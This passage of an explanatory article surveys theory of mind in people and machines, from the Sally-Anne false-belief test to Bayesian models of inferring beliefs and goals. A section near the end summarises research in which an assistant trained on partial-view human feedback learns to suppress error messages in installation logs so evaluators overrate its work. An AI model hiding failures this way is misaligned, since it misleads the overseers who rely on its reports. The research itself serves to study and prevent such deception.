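# How learning agents model what others believe, and why they fail at it

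## What it means to model another agent's belief

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, first in apes and then in children, and researchers in artificial intelligence now study it in machines. The best-known test is a short story about two dolls, Sally and Anne.

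An experimenter acts out a story in front of a child. Sally puts a marble into her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally put the marble there and didn't see Anne move it. A child who answers "the box" has named the place where the marble really is. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* that the experimenter usually also asks where the marble is now and where it was at the start. These questions let the experimenter tell a child who misjudged Sally's belief from a child who lost track of the marble.

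The observer (here, the child) is the agent that predicts or interprets the behaviour of another agent, the target (here, Sally).

The Sally–Anne story depends on Sally being out of the room when the object is moved. Bloom and German (2000) explain why in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose one animal knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees another animal searching for food. The first may well expect, correctly, that the second will go to the basket, but it can base this on where the chocolate is, without attributing any belief to the other animal. Small changes to the Sally–Anne story show when this way of predicting fails.

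| What happens | Where the marble is | Sally's state | Prediction from Sally's belief | Prediction from the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne leaves the marble alone | Basket | True belief | Basket | Basket |
| Anne moves it while Sally watches | Box | True belief | Box | Box |
| Anne moves it while Sally is out | Box | False belief | Basket | Box |
| Anne hides it in the box before Sally first comes in | Box | Ignorance | Either place | Box |

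The two methods agree in the first two rows, so more stories of those kinds would not distinguish them. They give different, definite answers only in the third row, where Sally has a false belief, meaning one that does not match the world. A false belief leads her with some confidence to one particular wrong place. In the last row Sally is ignorant, meaning she has no belief on the matter. Ignorance supports a much weaker prediction, because she may try the box, try the basket or ask somebody, and an observer that says "the box" could be right by luck.

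An observer could get even the third row right by following the rule "whoever missed the move will get it wrong", because with only two containers, getting it wrong means going to the basket. This rule is a shortcut, meaning it gives right answers on the test cases without tracking anyone's belief. Adding a third container, such as a drawer, prevents this because the rule doesn't specify whether Sally will go to the basket or the drawer, while her belief still implies the basket.

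The test is meant to detect what Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) call meta-representation, which means representing that someone else represents the world in a certain way, accurately or not.

### Goals, nested beliefs and points of view

People differ in both what they want and what they believe, and an observer can find it hard to tell which difference explains their behaviour. If Sally comes back and walks straight to Anne's box, she may have watched the move through the keyhole, or she may know nothing about it and want something else that Anne keeps in there. Discussing an early chimpanzee experiment in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1978) argued that we can infer what an animal thinks from its behaviour only if we assume something about what it wants, and vice versa. He warned against experiments that attend to one and leave the other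 uncontrolled. The Sally–Anne question avoids this problem by specifying Sally's goal, since it asks where she will look *for her marble*.

Goals also differ from beliefs because they cannot be false. A person who wants tea when the observer wants coffee has made no mistake. To test whether an observer tracks goals, an experimenter therefore needs a target who wants something the observer does not.

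Beliefs can be about other beliefs. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" describes a first-order belief, and "Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" describes a second-order one. The count excludes the observer's own belief. In the keyhole version of the story, Sally secretly sees the marble being moved to the box, so she will look there. Anne doesn't know that Sally saw the move, so she expects Sally to look in the basket. An observer that tracks only Sally's belief can predict where Sally will look, but not where Anne expects her to look. The nesting can go further, though Premack and Woodruff (1978), who began this line of research, thought that about four steps were enough to make people uncomfortable.

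People base much of what they believe on what they see, so tracking their beliefs relies on perspective-taking, the ability to work out what another person sees and how it looks to them. Developmental psychologists divide this ability into two levels. Level 1 is working out *what* another person can see, for example that someone across the table cannot see the spoon behind the cereal packet. Level 2 is working out *how* something looks to them. If a card with the figure 6 lies on the table, both people see it, but the person opposite sees a 9. The Sally–Anne test requires something close to level 1, since it is enough to notice that Sally was outside the room and did not see the object being moved.

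### The egocentric error

A child who says that Sally will look in the box is answering from their own knowledge. This is the most common example of an egocentric error, in which an observer predicts or interprets a target as if the target shared the observer's own knowledge, viewpoint or goals.

People can wrongly assume that others share their knowledge, viewpoint or goals. Someone may tell a new colleague to "put it in the usual folder" when nobody has told the colleague which folder that is. Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for the way knowing a fact biases a person's judgement of what someone ignorant of it believes. When two people face each other across a table, one may ask for "the cup on the left", meaning her own left, and get the wrong cup. A person who loves opera may give a relative opera tickets, assuming that the relative loves it too.

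Predicting others from oneself takes little effort and works whenever both parties know, see and want the same things, as people who live or work together often do. Beliefs are also mostly true. Bloom and German, following the psychologist Alan Leslie, point out that the purpose of beliefs is to be true, so reasoning about a false one means overriding the usually reliable habit of assuming that beliefs are true. Predicting from oneself fails only where the observer and target differ, so a test has to include those cases.

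An observer that forgets the story or guesses at random will make mistakes, but its mistakes are egocentric only if they are biased towards its own knowledge, viewpoint or goals. In the Sally–Anne story, the observer knows where the marble is, so "Sally will look where the marble is" and "Sally will look where I think it is" give the same answer. Giving the observer a false belief of its own could separate the two, but the standard story does not do this.

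### How machines come to predict others

Some of the artificial agents in this research are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a reward. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect, usually r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t, counting from 0, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers often use grid worlds, which look like simple board games. In one that Mao and colleagues describe, an agent moves around an 11-by-11 board with walls and four objects. It gains reward for reaching an object and loses some for every step and every collision with a wall. No part of that reward depends on anybody's beliefs.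 If a second agent shares the board, its beliefs matter to the first only as far as they affect the first agent's reward. They matter more under partial observability, where each agent sees only part of the state of the world, because two agents can then easily hold different beliefs about the same board.

A training objective is a quantity that training raises or lowers, together with the cases on which it is computed. The quantity might be reward, or it might be prediction error, the gap between what a neural network predicted and what happened. (A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training changes little by little.) The cases deserve as much attention as the quantity. Suppose a network is trained to predict where Sally will look for her marble, using a thousand stories, and she knows where it is in 990 of them. The egocentric shortcut "she looks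 where the marble is" gets 99 per cent of the stories right, and only the other ten could push the network towards anything better. If Sally had a false belief in half of the stories, the same shortcut would fail half of the time, and training to reduce the same prediction error would push the network away from it.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece that came next, its error is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1, and training lowers the average of this error. To generate text, a program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Companies then turn the model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, and with reinforcement learning in which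 the reward comes from human ratings or automatic checks. Most of the original text is by and about people, so a model that kept track of what a character knows would sometimes predict the next sentence better. But the text also contains many retellings of the Sally and Anne story, which a model might complete from memory, so how often a model answers such questions correctly does not show how it does so.

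### Where the research began

Premack and Woodruff wanted to know whether a chimpanzee has a theory of mind; they did not set out to study children or false beliefs. They used the term to mean that an individual "imputes mental states to himself and others", and called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because one can use them to make predictions. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second films of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that were, for instance, hung too high or lying outside the bars. The trainer froze the last five seconds of each film and gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. The trainer then left the room to avoid giving the answer away. Later films showed problems without food, such as a locked cage, for which the solution was a picture of a key.

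When a chimpanzee chooses the photographs that show how a man could reach some bananas, it might be completing a sequence it knows from its own life. It might instead be attributing to the man a wish for the bananas and knowledge of how to get them, the explanation Premack and Woodruff preferred. Or it might be putting itself in his place and choosing what it would do there, which they called the empathy view. This third explanation is egocentric prediction, and they proposed testing it by changing the man. If the chimpanzee makes the same choices whoever is in the cage, it is considering only what it would do itself. They added in a note that "what I would do if I were a three-year-old child" is different, because the chimpanzee would first have to know what a three-year-old knows, and that already looks like theory of mind.

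The journal printed their article with comments from other scholars. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others objected that a correct prediction proves little when the observer could have made it from the actual state of the world. They wanted cases in which the target's belief is false (Dennett 1978, *Beliefs about Beliefs*). Dennett's idea went back to a puppet show he watched in 1964, according to *An Intellectualist Fossil*, an episode of the podcast Neurodiving on which he was a guest. He also thought that experimenters should look for spontaneous reactions such as laughter, because answers to verbal questions would be impossible to interpret. Bennett made a similar suggestion, which was to let the chimpanzee see someone turn a key while the man is not looking, and then put her in a situation where her own best move depends on what the man will do. Her actions in pursuit of her own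 goals would then reveal her prediction, and nobody would have to guess what she thought her task was.

Psychologists adopted the false-belief scenario and mostly kept the verbal question. In 1983 the Austrian psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first false-belief study with children. Cognition and Culture's *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?* retells the story they used. Maxi and his mother put a chocolate bar in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is away, his mother uses some of it for a cake and puts the rest in a green cupboard. Maxi comes back wanting chocolate. Where will he look? Perner told Apperly in *Oral History Interview* (2008) that the work grew out of Wimmer's research on how children understand stories and deception, and that its debt to the philosophy of mind and language set the new field apart from earlier child psychology.

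Two years later, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) proposed in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* that autistic children have a specific difficulty in attributing beliefs. To test this, they simplified the puppet story into one about Sally and Anne, which became the standard version.

Bloom and German accept the logic of the test but dispute what people conclude from it. A child has to follow two characters, remember both hiding places, realise that Sally could not have seen the move, and understand that the question is where she *will* look, not where she *should*. A child who understands belief can still fail at any of these steps. Understanding minds also involves more than false beliefs, since a child can read someone's intentions or notice what they are attending to without considering that they might be mistaken. On their view, a pass is informative, but a failure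 often doesn't show that the child lacks an understanding of belief. A pass by a machine needs more careful interpretation because, unlike a two-year-old, the network may have been trained on the story or thousands like it.

### Why a machine would need it

Mao and colleagues connect this ability with cooperation, because a machine that shares a task with someone has to predict what that person will do. Suppose a household robot has moved the scissors from a drawer to a shelf and then sees its owner walk to the drawer. If the robot predicts from its own knowledge alone, it either can't explain this or concludes that the owner wants something else from the drawer. If it also tracks what the owner believes, it can say where the scissors are before the owner opens the drawer.

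A tutoring program needs to tell ignorance from false belief, because the remedies differ. A pupil who has never met negative numbers needs an explanation, but one who is sure that −5 is greater than −3 will interpret new explanations to fit that mistake until someone identifies it. The tutor always knows the answer, so the curse of knowledge is a risk.

In negotiation, the parties' goals differ from the start, and second-order beliefs matter a great deal. A program that buys a used car for someone should estimate the lowest price the seller would take, and also what the seller thinks the buyer is willing to pay, because the seller's next offer depends on that belief. If the program assumes that the seller knows the buyer's limit, it may offer the full amount at once and pay more than it had to.

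## Mathematical models of inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour

In the Sally–Anne test, the observer knows what Sally wants and has to predict what she will do. Outside such tests, an observer more often sees what somebody does and has to infer what that person wants and believes. Researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence have built mathematical models of how an ideal observer would make this inference. The models start with a single agent acting on incomplete information, because an observer can infer beliefs and goals from a decision only if it has a theory of how the agent decides.

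### One agent that cannot see everything

The standard description of such an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of the states the world might be in, the actions the agent can take and a reward for each action in each state. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and an observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability that the agent then observes o. The agent never sees the state itself. It keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state, and after each action and observation it computes a new belief b′:

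b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ b(s) T(s, a, s′)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the agent must rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The sum gives the agent's prediction of the state of the world after the action, and the first factor corrects that prediction using what the agent observed.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, illustrate this with a well-known game. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for finding the prize, loses 100 for meeting the tiger and loses 1 each time it listens. When it listens, it hears a growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. One growl from the left raises this to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. With one move remaining,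 opening the right-hand door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that the tiger is on the left. This is better than listening only if p is above 0.9, so the agent should open the door after two growls but not after one. It doesn't need to remember the growls, because its current belief contains all the information from them that is relevant to the decision.

### Turning the planner round

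Somebody watching this agent can see which door it opens, but not what it believes or how much it fears tigers. If the observer knows how such agents plan, it can calculate how likely each action would be under every combination of belief and goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination:

P(belief, goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The last factor is the prior, which is what the observer thought before it saw anything, and the factor before it comes from the planner. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) was the first paper to explain how people infer beliefs and desires together by inverting a POMDP in this way. Earlier models of the same kind inferred only goals or preferences. The planner in the 2011 model usually picks the best action but sometimes errs. It takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β × value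 of a), so a β of 0 produces random behaviour and a large β produces almost perfect choices.

Baker and his co-authors infer beliefs and goals together because different combinations of the two can lead to the same action. They describe Harold, who walks across campus to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may want a book and wrongly believe the library is open. Or he may be almost sure it is closed, but need the book so badly that he tries anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box.

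In a smaller example, tea used to be in the left cupboard and coffee in the right, but the observer knows that somebody has swapped them. The target may not know about the swap. She wants either tea or coffee, which the observer considers equally likely, and 90 per cent of the time she picks the cupboard she thinks holds her drink. This time she picks the left cupboard.

An observer that uses only the true, swapped world notes that the left cupboard contains coffee. A coffee drinker would go there 90 per cent of the time and a tea drinker 10 per cent, so this observer gives tea a probability of 0.10. Now let q be the probability that she missed the swap:

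P(left | tea) = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

P(left | coffee) = 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q

These add up to 1, so the probability that she wants tea, given that she went left, is 0.1 + 0.8q. An observer that puts q at 0.8 gets 0.74. At q = 0.5 the probability is 0.5, and the observer learns nothing from her choice about which drink she wants. The first two observers saw the same movement and agree about how she plans, so they differ about what she wants only because they differ about what she knows. An observer that is wrong about her belief will therefore misjudge her goal too.

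With q at 0.8, the full result covers four combinations:

| | Missed the swap | Knows about the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Wants tea | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Wants coffee | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The first column still adds up to 0.80, so seeing her go left hasn't changed the overall probability that she missed the swap. But that probability now depends on what she wanted. It rises to 0.97 if she then mentions that she wanted tea, and falls to 0.31 if she mentions coffee.

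More evidence of the same kind doesn't settle which drink she wants. Suppose she only points to the left cupboard, three times, before anybody opens it. For the observer that uses the true world, the probability that she wants tea falls from 0.10 after the first time to about 0.001 after the third. For the observer that allows for a false belief, it rises from 0.74 to 0.80 and can never get past 0.80, because a tea drinker who missed the swap points in exactly the same way as a coffee drinker who knows about it. A different kind of evidence helps far more. Suppose instead that she opens the left cupboard, sees the coffee and moves on to the right one. By then she knows where everything is, and a tea drinker is nine times as likely as a coffee drinker to move on. The observer that allows for a false belief goes from 0.74 to 0.96. The other observer only gets back to 0.50, because it counts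 her first step as evidence for coffee and her second as equally strong evidence for tea.

### Comparing the model with people

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested a fuller version of the model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. They showed people animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus where Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks share two parking spots, one truck to a spot. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck from his office door. He walks past it and round a building, finds the Lebanese truck on the far side, and goes back to the Korean one. People concluded that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears.

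The model reaches the same conclusion by splitting the problem into parts. Writing S for the situation, P for what the student perceives, B₀ and B₁ for his beliefs before and after perceiving it, D for his desires and A for his action:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

From right to left, these factors represent what the observer thought beforehand, what the student can see from where he stands, how seeing it changes his belief, and how he then acts. With the perception factor, the observer can also infer the student's belief from what he could see, not only from what he did. In the cupboard example, finding out whether the target was in the kitchen during the swap would determine q without interpreting her choice.

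Sixteen adults rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people knew which of three food carts the student preferred but couldn't see the carts, and had to infer their locations from his route. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three rivals. One assumed that the student always knows where every truck is. Another assumed that he doesn't mind how far he walks. The third ignored mental states and predicted people's ratings from features of the student's movement, such as whether he moved towards a truck. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, on scenarios not used to fit the model.

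| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Positions of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement features only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model in which the student knows the true state makes the same assumption as the observer that uses only the swapped world. As expected, it fails completely on beliefs, but it also does worse on desires, just as that observer misjudged the drink. The movement features are a stronger alternative, since they predict belief ratings as well as the full model does. However, they needed ten fitted weights to do this and another 48 for the second experiment, where they did much worse, while the full model used the same principles in both experiments.

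People's judgements about beliefs also varied more than their judgements about desires, and the full model matched the belief judgements less closely. Baker and colleagues found the same difference in their 2011 study. They suggested that actions often show a goal directly, as when a hand moves towards a glass, but no movement shows as directly what the person thinks is in the glass.

### What the observer has to assume

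The formula works because the observer assumes that the target acts more or less rationally. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) notes that without this assumption, an infinite number of explanations would fit any behaviour. The experiments relied on it too. Of the 78 possible food-truck scenarios, five showed routes that no rational student would take, whatever he believed or wanted. The 2011 analysis included these five, which produced most of the largest errors, but the 2017 analysis left them out.

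People often plan badly. Baker and colleagues accept this, but point out that the experiments measure how people interpret others' actions rather than how people plan. Observers might assume that others act rationally even when they don't. The model would then describe the observers well, but its inferences about the people they observe would be wrong.

The observer also needs a list of possible beliefs and goals. Bayes' rule can only share out probability among the items on the list, so if the list leaves out tea, the observer can never infer it, whatever the agent does. In the food-truck experiments the researchers could list every arrangement of trucks. In larger worlds the lists grow quickly, and finding the best plan in a POMDP is in general too much work for any computer. Recent systems reduce the work. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025)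 breaks a belief down into separate probabilities for where each object is. *AutoToM* (2025) builds its model of the agent automatically, since a question about a goal may need different variables from a question about what somebody thinks somebody else believes. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) connected the approach with language. People watched an agent solve a puzzle with doors, keys and hidden objects, and judged sentences about what it believed. A model that inferred goals, beliefs and plans together matched their judgements much better than pure logical deduction, a model without mental states, or one that ignored the agent's plans.

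In all this work, researchers supply the planner. A learning agent has to acquire one, and an easy source is its own policy. The mathematical models describe what an ideal observer would conclude, but they don't predict whether training will produce such an observer. That depends partly on how often the training cases involve false beliefs.

### Two agents that model each other

The observer's actions don't affect the student looking for lunch. But when two agents act in the same world, each has to predict the other, and the other's next move may depend on what it believes about the first. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extended the POMDP to cover this by making the other agent part of the state. In their interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, agent *i* assigns probabilities to pairs of a physical state and a model of agent *j*. The simplest models of *j* involve no mental states and may, for instance,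 treat all its actions as equally likely. Others, called intentional models, give *j* its own beliefs, preferences and rational planning.

After each move, *i* has to work out what *j* probably did and what *j* probably observed, because it can see neither directly. It infers *j*'s probable action by solving *j*'s decision problem under each model, and it also has to work out how *j*'s probable observation changed *j*'s belief.

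In the two-player tiger game, each agent can listen or open a door. Opening a door resets the tiger's position at random, and each agent can usually hear the other's door creak. Suppose *i* has no idea where the tiger is and knows that *j* doesn't either. Agent *i* listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak, so its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85. It can infer that *j* also listened, but not what *j* heard. Agent *j*'s belief is now 0.85 if it heard a growl from the left and 0.15 if it heard one from the right. Given what *i* knows, the probability that *j* now thinks the tiger is more likely on the left is 0.85² + 0.15², or 0.745. An agent that assumed *j* had heard the same growl would make an egocentric error and put this probability at 1.

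To test how much this extra work helps, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared *i* with an agent that treats *j* as noise, always giving it a 0.8 chance of listening and a 0.1 chance of opening each door. With one move left, the two agents expect equal rewards. With two left, *i* expects more, but only because it knows *j* will act differently on its last move. Tracking *j*'s beliefs starts to increase *i*'s expected reward with three moves left. In one such case, *i* could calculate a 0.966 chance that *j* would listen next. It could also make better use of a creak. If *j* has just opened a door, the tiger has probably moved, so *i* should disregard every growl it heard earlier.

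If *j* can have beliefs about *i*, these may include beliefs about what *i* believes about *j*, and so on without end. No program can compute exactly with infinitely nested beliefs, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build them up in levels, from level 0 to a chosen maximum. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats everybody else as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 agents, and a level-2 agent also has beliefs about level-1 agents. The observer in the food-truck model is at level 1. In the Sally–Anne story, such an observer can work out what Sally thinks about the marble, but it would need to be at level 2 to work out what Anne thinks Sally thinks.

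Each extra level greatly increases the computation. With M possible models at every level, an agent at level *l* has to solve on the order of M to the power *l* ordinary POMDPs, each of which may already be very hard. But an agent that stops early can fail to predict an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does. Adding levels cannot remove the problem completely, because a perfect agent would have to model the other agent's model of itself, and this self-reference leads to an impossibility result that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare with Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

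Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to approximate nested beliefs instead of calculating them. They use another tiger game to explain one difficulty. One player listens at the doors, and each time there is a 50 per cent chance of a growl that reveals where the tiger is. A second player, further away, can tell whether the tiger growled but not from which side. After a growl, she knows that the first player knows where the tiger is, but she doesn't know herself. A network that learns from one guess at a time drawn from the first player's belief will miss this, because each guess is "left" half the time whether or not the tiger growled. Drawing several guesses at once reveals the difference, because after a growl they are all the same. Five guesses are then all "left" with probability 0.5, compared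 with 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, after silence. The computation this method needs also rises exponentially with the order of belief, but agents with such belief models did better than equally large agents without them, and higher orders did better than lower ones.

### Learning what mistaken people want

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. A program might use it to learn someone's preferences without asking them to write them down. Most versions assume that people choose the best option, apart from random errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that people's errors follow patterns. If someone smokes every day but wants to quit, a program that assumes random errors will infer that she values smoking, and it may still predict her next cigarette very well.

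They therefore wrote a planner whose agents can make two human kinds of mistake. The agents can hold false beliefs, and they can discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward at delay *d* counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* sets how impatient the agent is. An agent with *k* = 1 and delays counted in days prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 comes, it switches to the $100. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee such changes. If it prefers a vegetarian café, it may take the shortest route there, pass a doughnut shop and give in. A "sophisticated" agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

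The program jointly infers utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of agent from a few routes through a grid of restaurants. The longer route to the café passes a noodle shop. If the shop is closed and the agent might not know it, the program finds another explanation for the detour: the agent wanted noodles and believed the shop was open. People often gave this explanation too when Evans and his co-authors asked them to explain the same route.

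In another test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the longer route. A program that did not account for temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The fuller program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges agreed. The margin of error on the human figure was 7 points, so an even split is possible. The result is stronger evidence against simply counting choices, since counting would have favoured the doughnut shop by two to one.

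### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

Evans and colleagues chose in advance which mistakes their agents could make. Ideally, an observer would learn people's mistakes from behaviour along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. They suppose that the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so watching for longer would teach it nothing. The observer has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

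Every reward function is compatible with the observed policy π, because some planner outputs π whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but its consequences are serious. In the cupboard example, the target may want tea and have missed the swap, or want coffee and know about it. She may also want nothing and go left out of habit, enjoy going left for its own sake, or hate going left and always do whatever she likes least. All of these produce the same policy, but a helper would have to treat them very differently.

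Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities. Some don't affect what the person should do, such as whether every reward is doubled. Others disappear once the observer has watched the person act in enough different environments. Watching an irrational person in more environments may not help, because a planner can be wrong in a different way in each. If the observer can't rule out any reward function, then for any policy a helper follows on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible policy by at least half the largest shortfall any helper could have.

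An observer who prefers simple explanations still can't pick out the sensible pair, or even tell someone's values from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A short addition to the program for the simplest pair that fits the behaviour computes the policy π, and a few more lines turn π into one of the absurd pairs, such as "wants nothing and does π regardless". The absurd pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both parts of a pair, so that the person wants the opposite and plans perversely, also adds very little length.

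The second half of their argument is less secure, because it is a conjecture that they support with reasons but don't prove. They argue that the sensible pair is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each human bias is, and because views of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person from one occasion to another. The results about simplicity also require a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program.

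People infer each other's goals and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they did not derive these assumptions from behaviour alone. The food-truck model also relies on assumptions, namely that students plan near-rationally and see what is in their line of sight. Neither is unreasonable, but both come from the researchers rather than from the students' behaviour. Weaker assumptions may sometimes be enough. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume only that the person starts out acting badly and improves with experience. They prove that some methods of inferring preferences then have guarantees, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

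### Evaluators who see only part of what an AI did

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human evaluators choose which of two results from an AI assistant they prefer. The training program infers a reward function from these preferences and trains the assistant to increase that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the evaluators see only part of what the assistant did.

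Let G(s) be the return of a whole history s, meaning its total reward by the evaluator's own standards. The usual method assumes that the evaluator prefers history s to history s′ with probability σ(β[G(s) − G(s′)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. But an evaluator who sees only an observation o, such as a log file, has to guess which history produced it. Lang and colleagues represent these guesses as a table of probabilities B(s | o). The evaluator then compares average returns under these probabilities instead of true returns. A training program that ignores this difference treats the evaluator as if she knew everything that happened, much as the observer in the cupboard example treated the target. It therefore learns how good each history looks to her and trains the assistant to produce histories that look good.

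This can go wrong in two ways, which Lang and colleagues define by comparison with the truly best policy. In "deceptive inflation", the assistant looks better than that policy would and makes evaluators overestimate its results more. In "overjustification", it makes them underestimate its results less, but earns less true return. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and the truly best policy is not optimal according to the method, then any assistant that is optimal according to the method but not truly optimal must do at least one of these. The proof relies on the fact that apparent return equals true return plus average overestimation minus average underestimation. The assistant has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return, so on average evaluators must overestimate its results more or underestimate them less. The assistant doesn't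 need to represent what evaluators believe for this to happen, because training rewards any behaviour that happens to exploit their mistaken beliefs.

In both of their examples, an assistant installs software and an evaluator reads the log. In the first, the assistant can suppress error messages. When a package called CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation. If she isn't suspicious enough, the assistant learns to hide errors. In the second, a successful installation of a package called NumPy appears in the log only if the assistant turns on long, detailed messages, which the evaluator dislikes. If she is too suspicious when NumPy doesn't appear, the assistant learns to produce those messages anyway.

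Lang and colleagues then gave the training program the evaluator's beliefs and ran both versions with a simulated evaluator:

| Package | Evaluator's belief when the log is silent | Usual method learns to | With her beliefs included, it learns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% that a failure was hidden | Hide errors | Hide errors |
| CUDA | 90% that a failure was hidden | Install with normal messages | Skip it (best) |
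| NumPy | 90% that installation succeeded | Skip it | Install with normal messages (best) |
| NumPy | 10% that installation succeeded | Install with long messages | Install with normal messages (best) |

Including the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three cases out of four, while the usual method never found it. The fourth case failed because different reward functions can lead her to make the same choices. Suppose that two histories produce the same log and she considers them equally likely. Returns of 4 and 4 have the same average as returns of 10 and −2, so she would choose between logs in the same way in either case, however many choices the program collected. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Her feedback therefore determines only the average value of these two outcomes, and the program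 may infer a reward function that favours suppressing errors. In theory, the second CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck.

In general, two return functions are indistinguishable if they differ by a constant plus some G′ for which B·G′ = 0, meaning that G′ averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. G′ must also be a possible sum of rewards for individual states. In the NumPy example, only G′ = 0 meets both conditions, so knowing the evaluator's beliefs is enough to recover what she wants. Lang and colleagues prove that in such cases, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

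Outside a simulation, someone would have to find out what the evaluators believe. Beliefs differ between evaluators, and nobody has a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what evaluators expect about the features they care about. Developers could also have some cases fully inspected, or let evaluators question the AI about what happened, though questioning it would require a way to find out what the AI itself believes.

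## Experiments with people and animals

The adults who watched the animated student look for lunch were unhurried and had no other task, and they judged his beliefs much as an ideal observer would. Young children, apes and busy adults do less well. People often err by overestimating how much of their own knowledge others share.

### Children and the false-belief question

*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies with 591 conditions. Each condition was one group of children of similar age doing one version of a false-belief task. Many versions resembled the story of Sally and Anne. Others used a box with unexpected contents. For example, a child opens a crayon box, finds sweets, and then says what somebody who has never looked inside will think it contains.

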